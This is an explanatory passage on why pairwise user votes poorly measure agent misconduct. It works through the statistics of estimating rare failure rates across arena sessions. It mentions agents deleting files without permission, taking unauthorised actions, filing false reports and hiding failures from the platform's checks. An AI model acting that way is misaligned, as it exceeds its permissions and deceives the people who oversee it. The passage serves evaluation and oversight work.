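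Votes on answers are a poor way to measure these qualities. The evidence is often in the record of what the agent did, not in its final message, and a voter who believes a false report has no reason to vote against it. A vote is also relative, so if both agents delete a file without permission, one of them still wins. People who depend on an agent need to know how often it does such things, but a pairwise score only shows which of two agents users liked better.

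Counting failures directly gives a rate, but measuring the rate of rare failures takes many sessions. If the 90,000 sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A model that took an unauthorised action in 1% of them would have about 33 cases, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points on its rate. That is enough to distinguish it from a model with a rate of 2%, but not from one with a rate of 1.3%. The count also includes only the failures that Arena's checks detect, so an agent that hides its failures well would still look better than it is.
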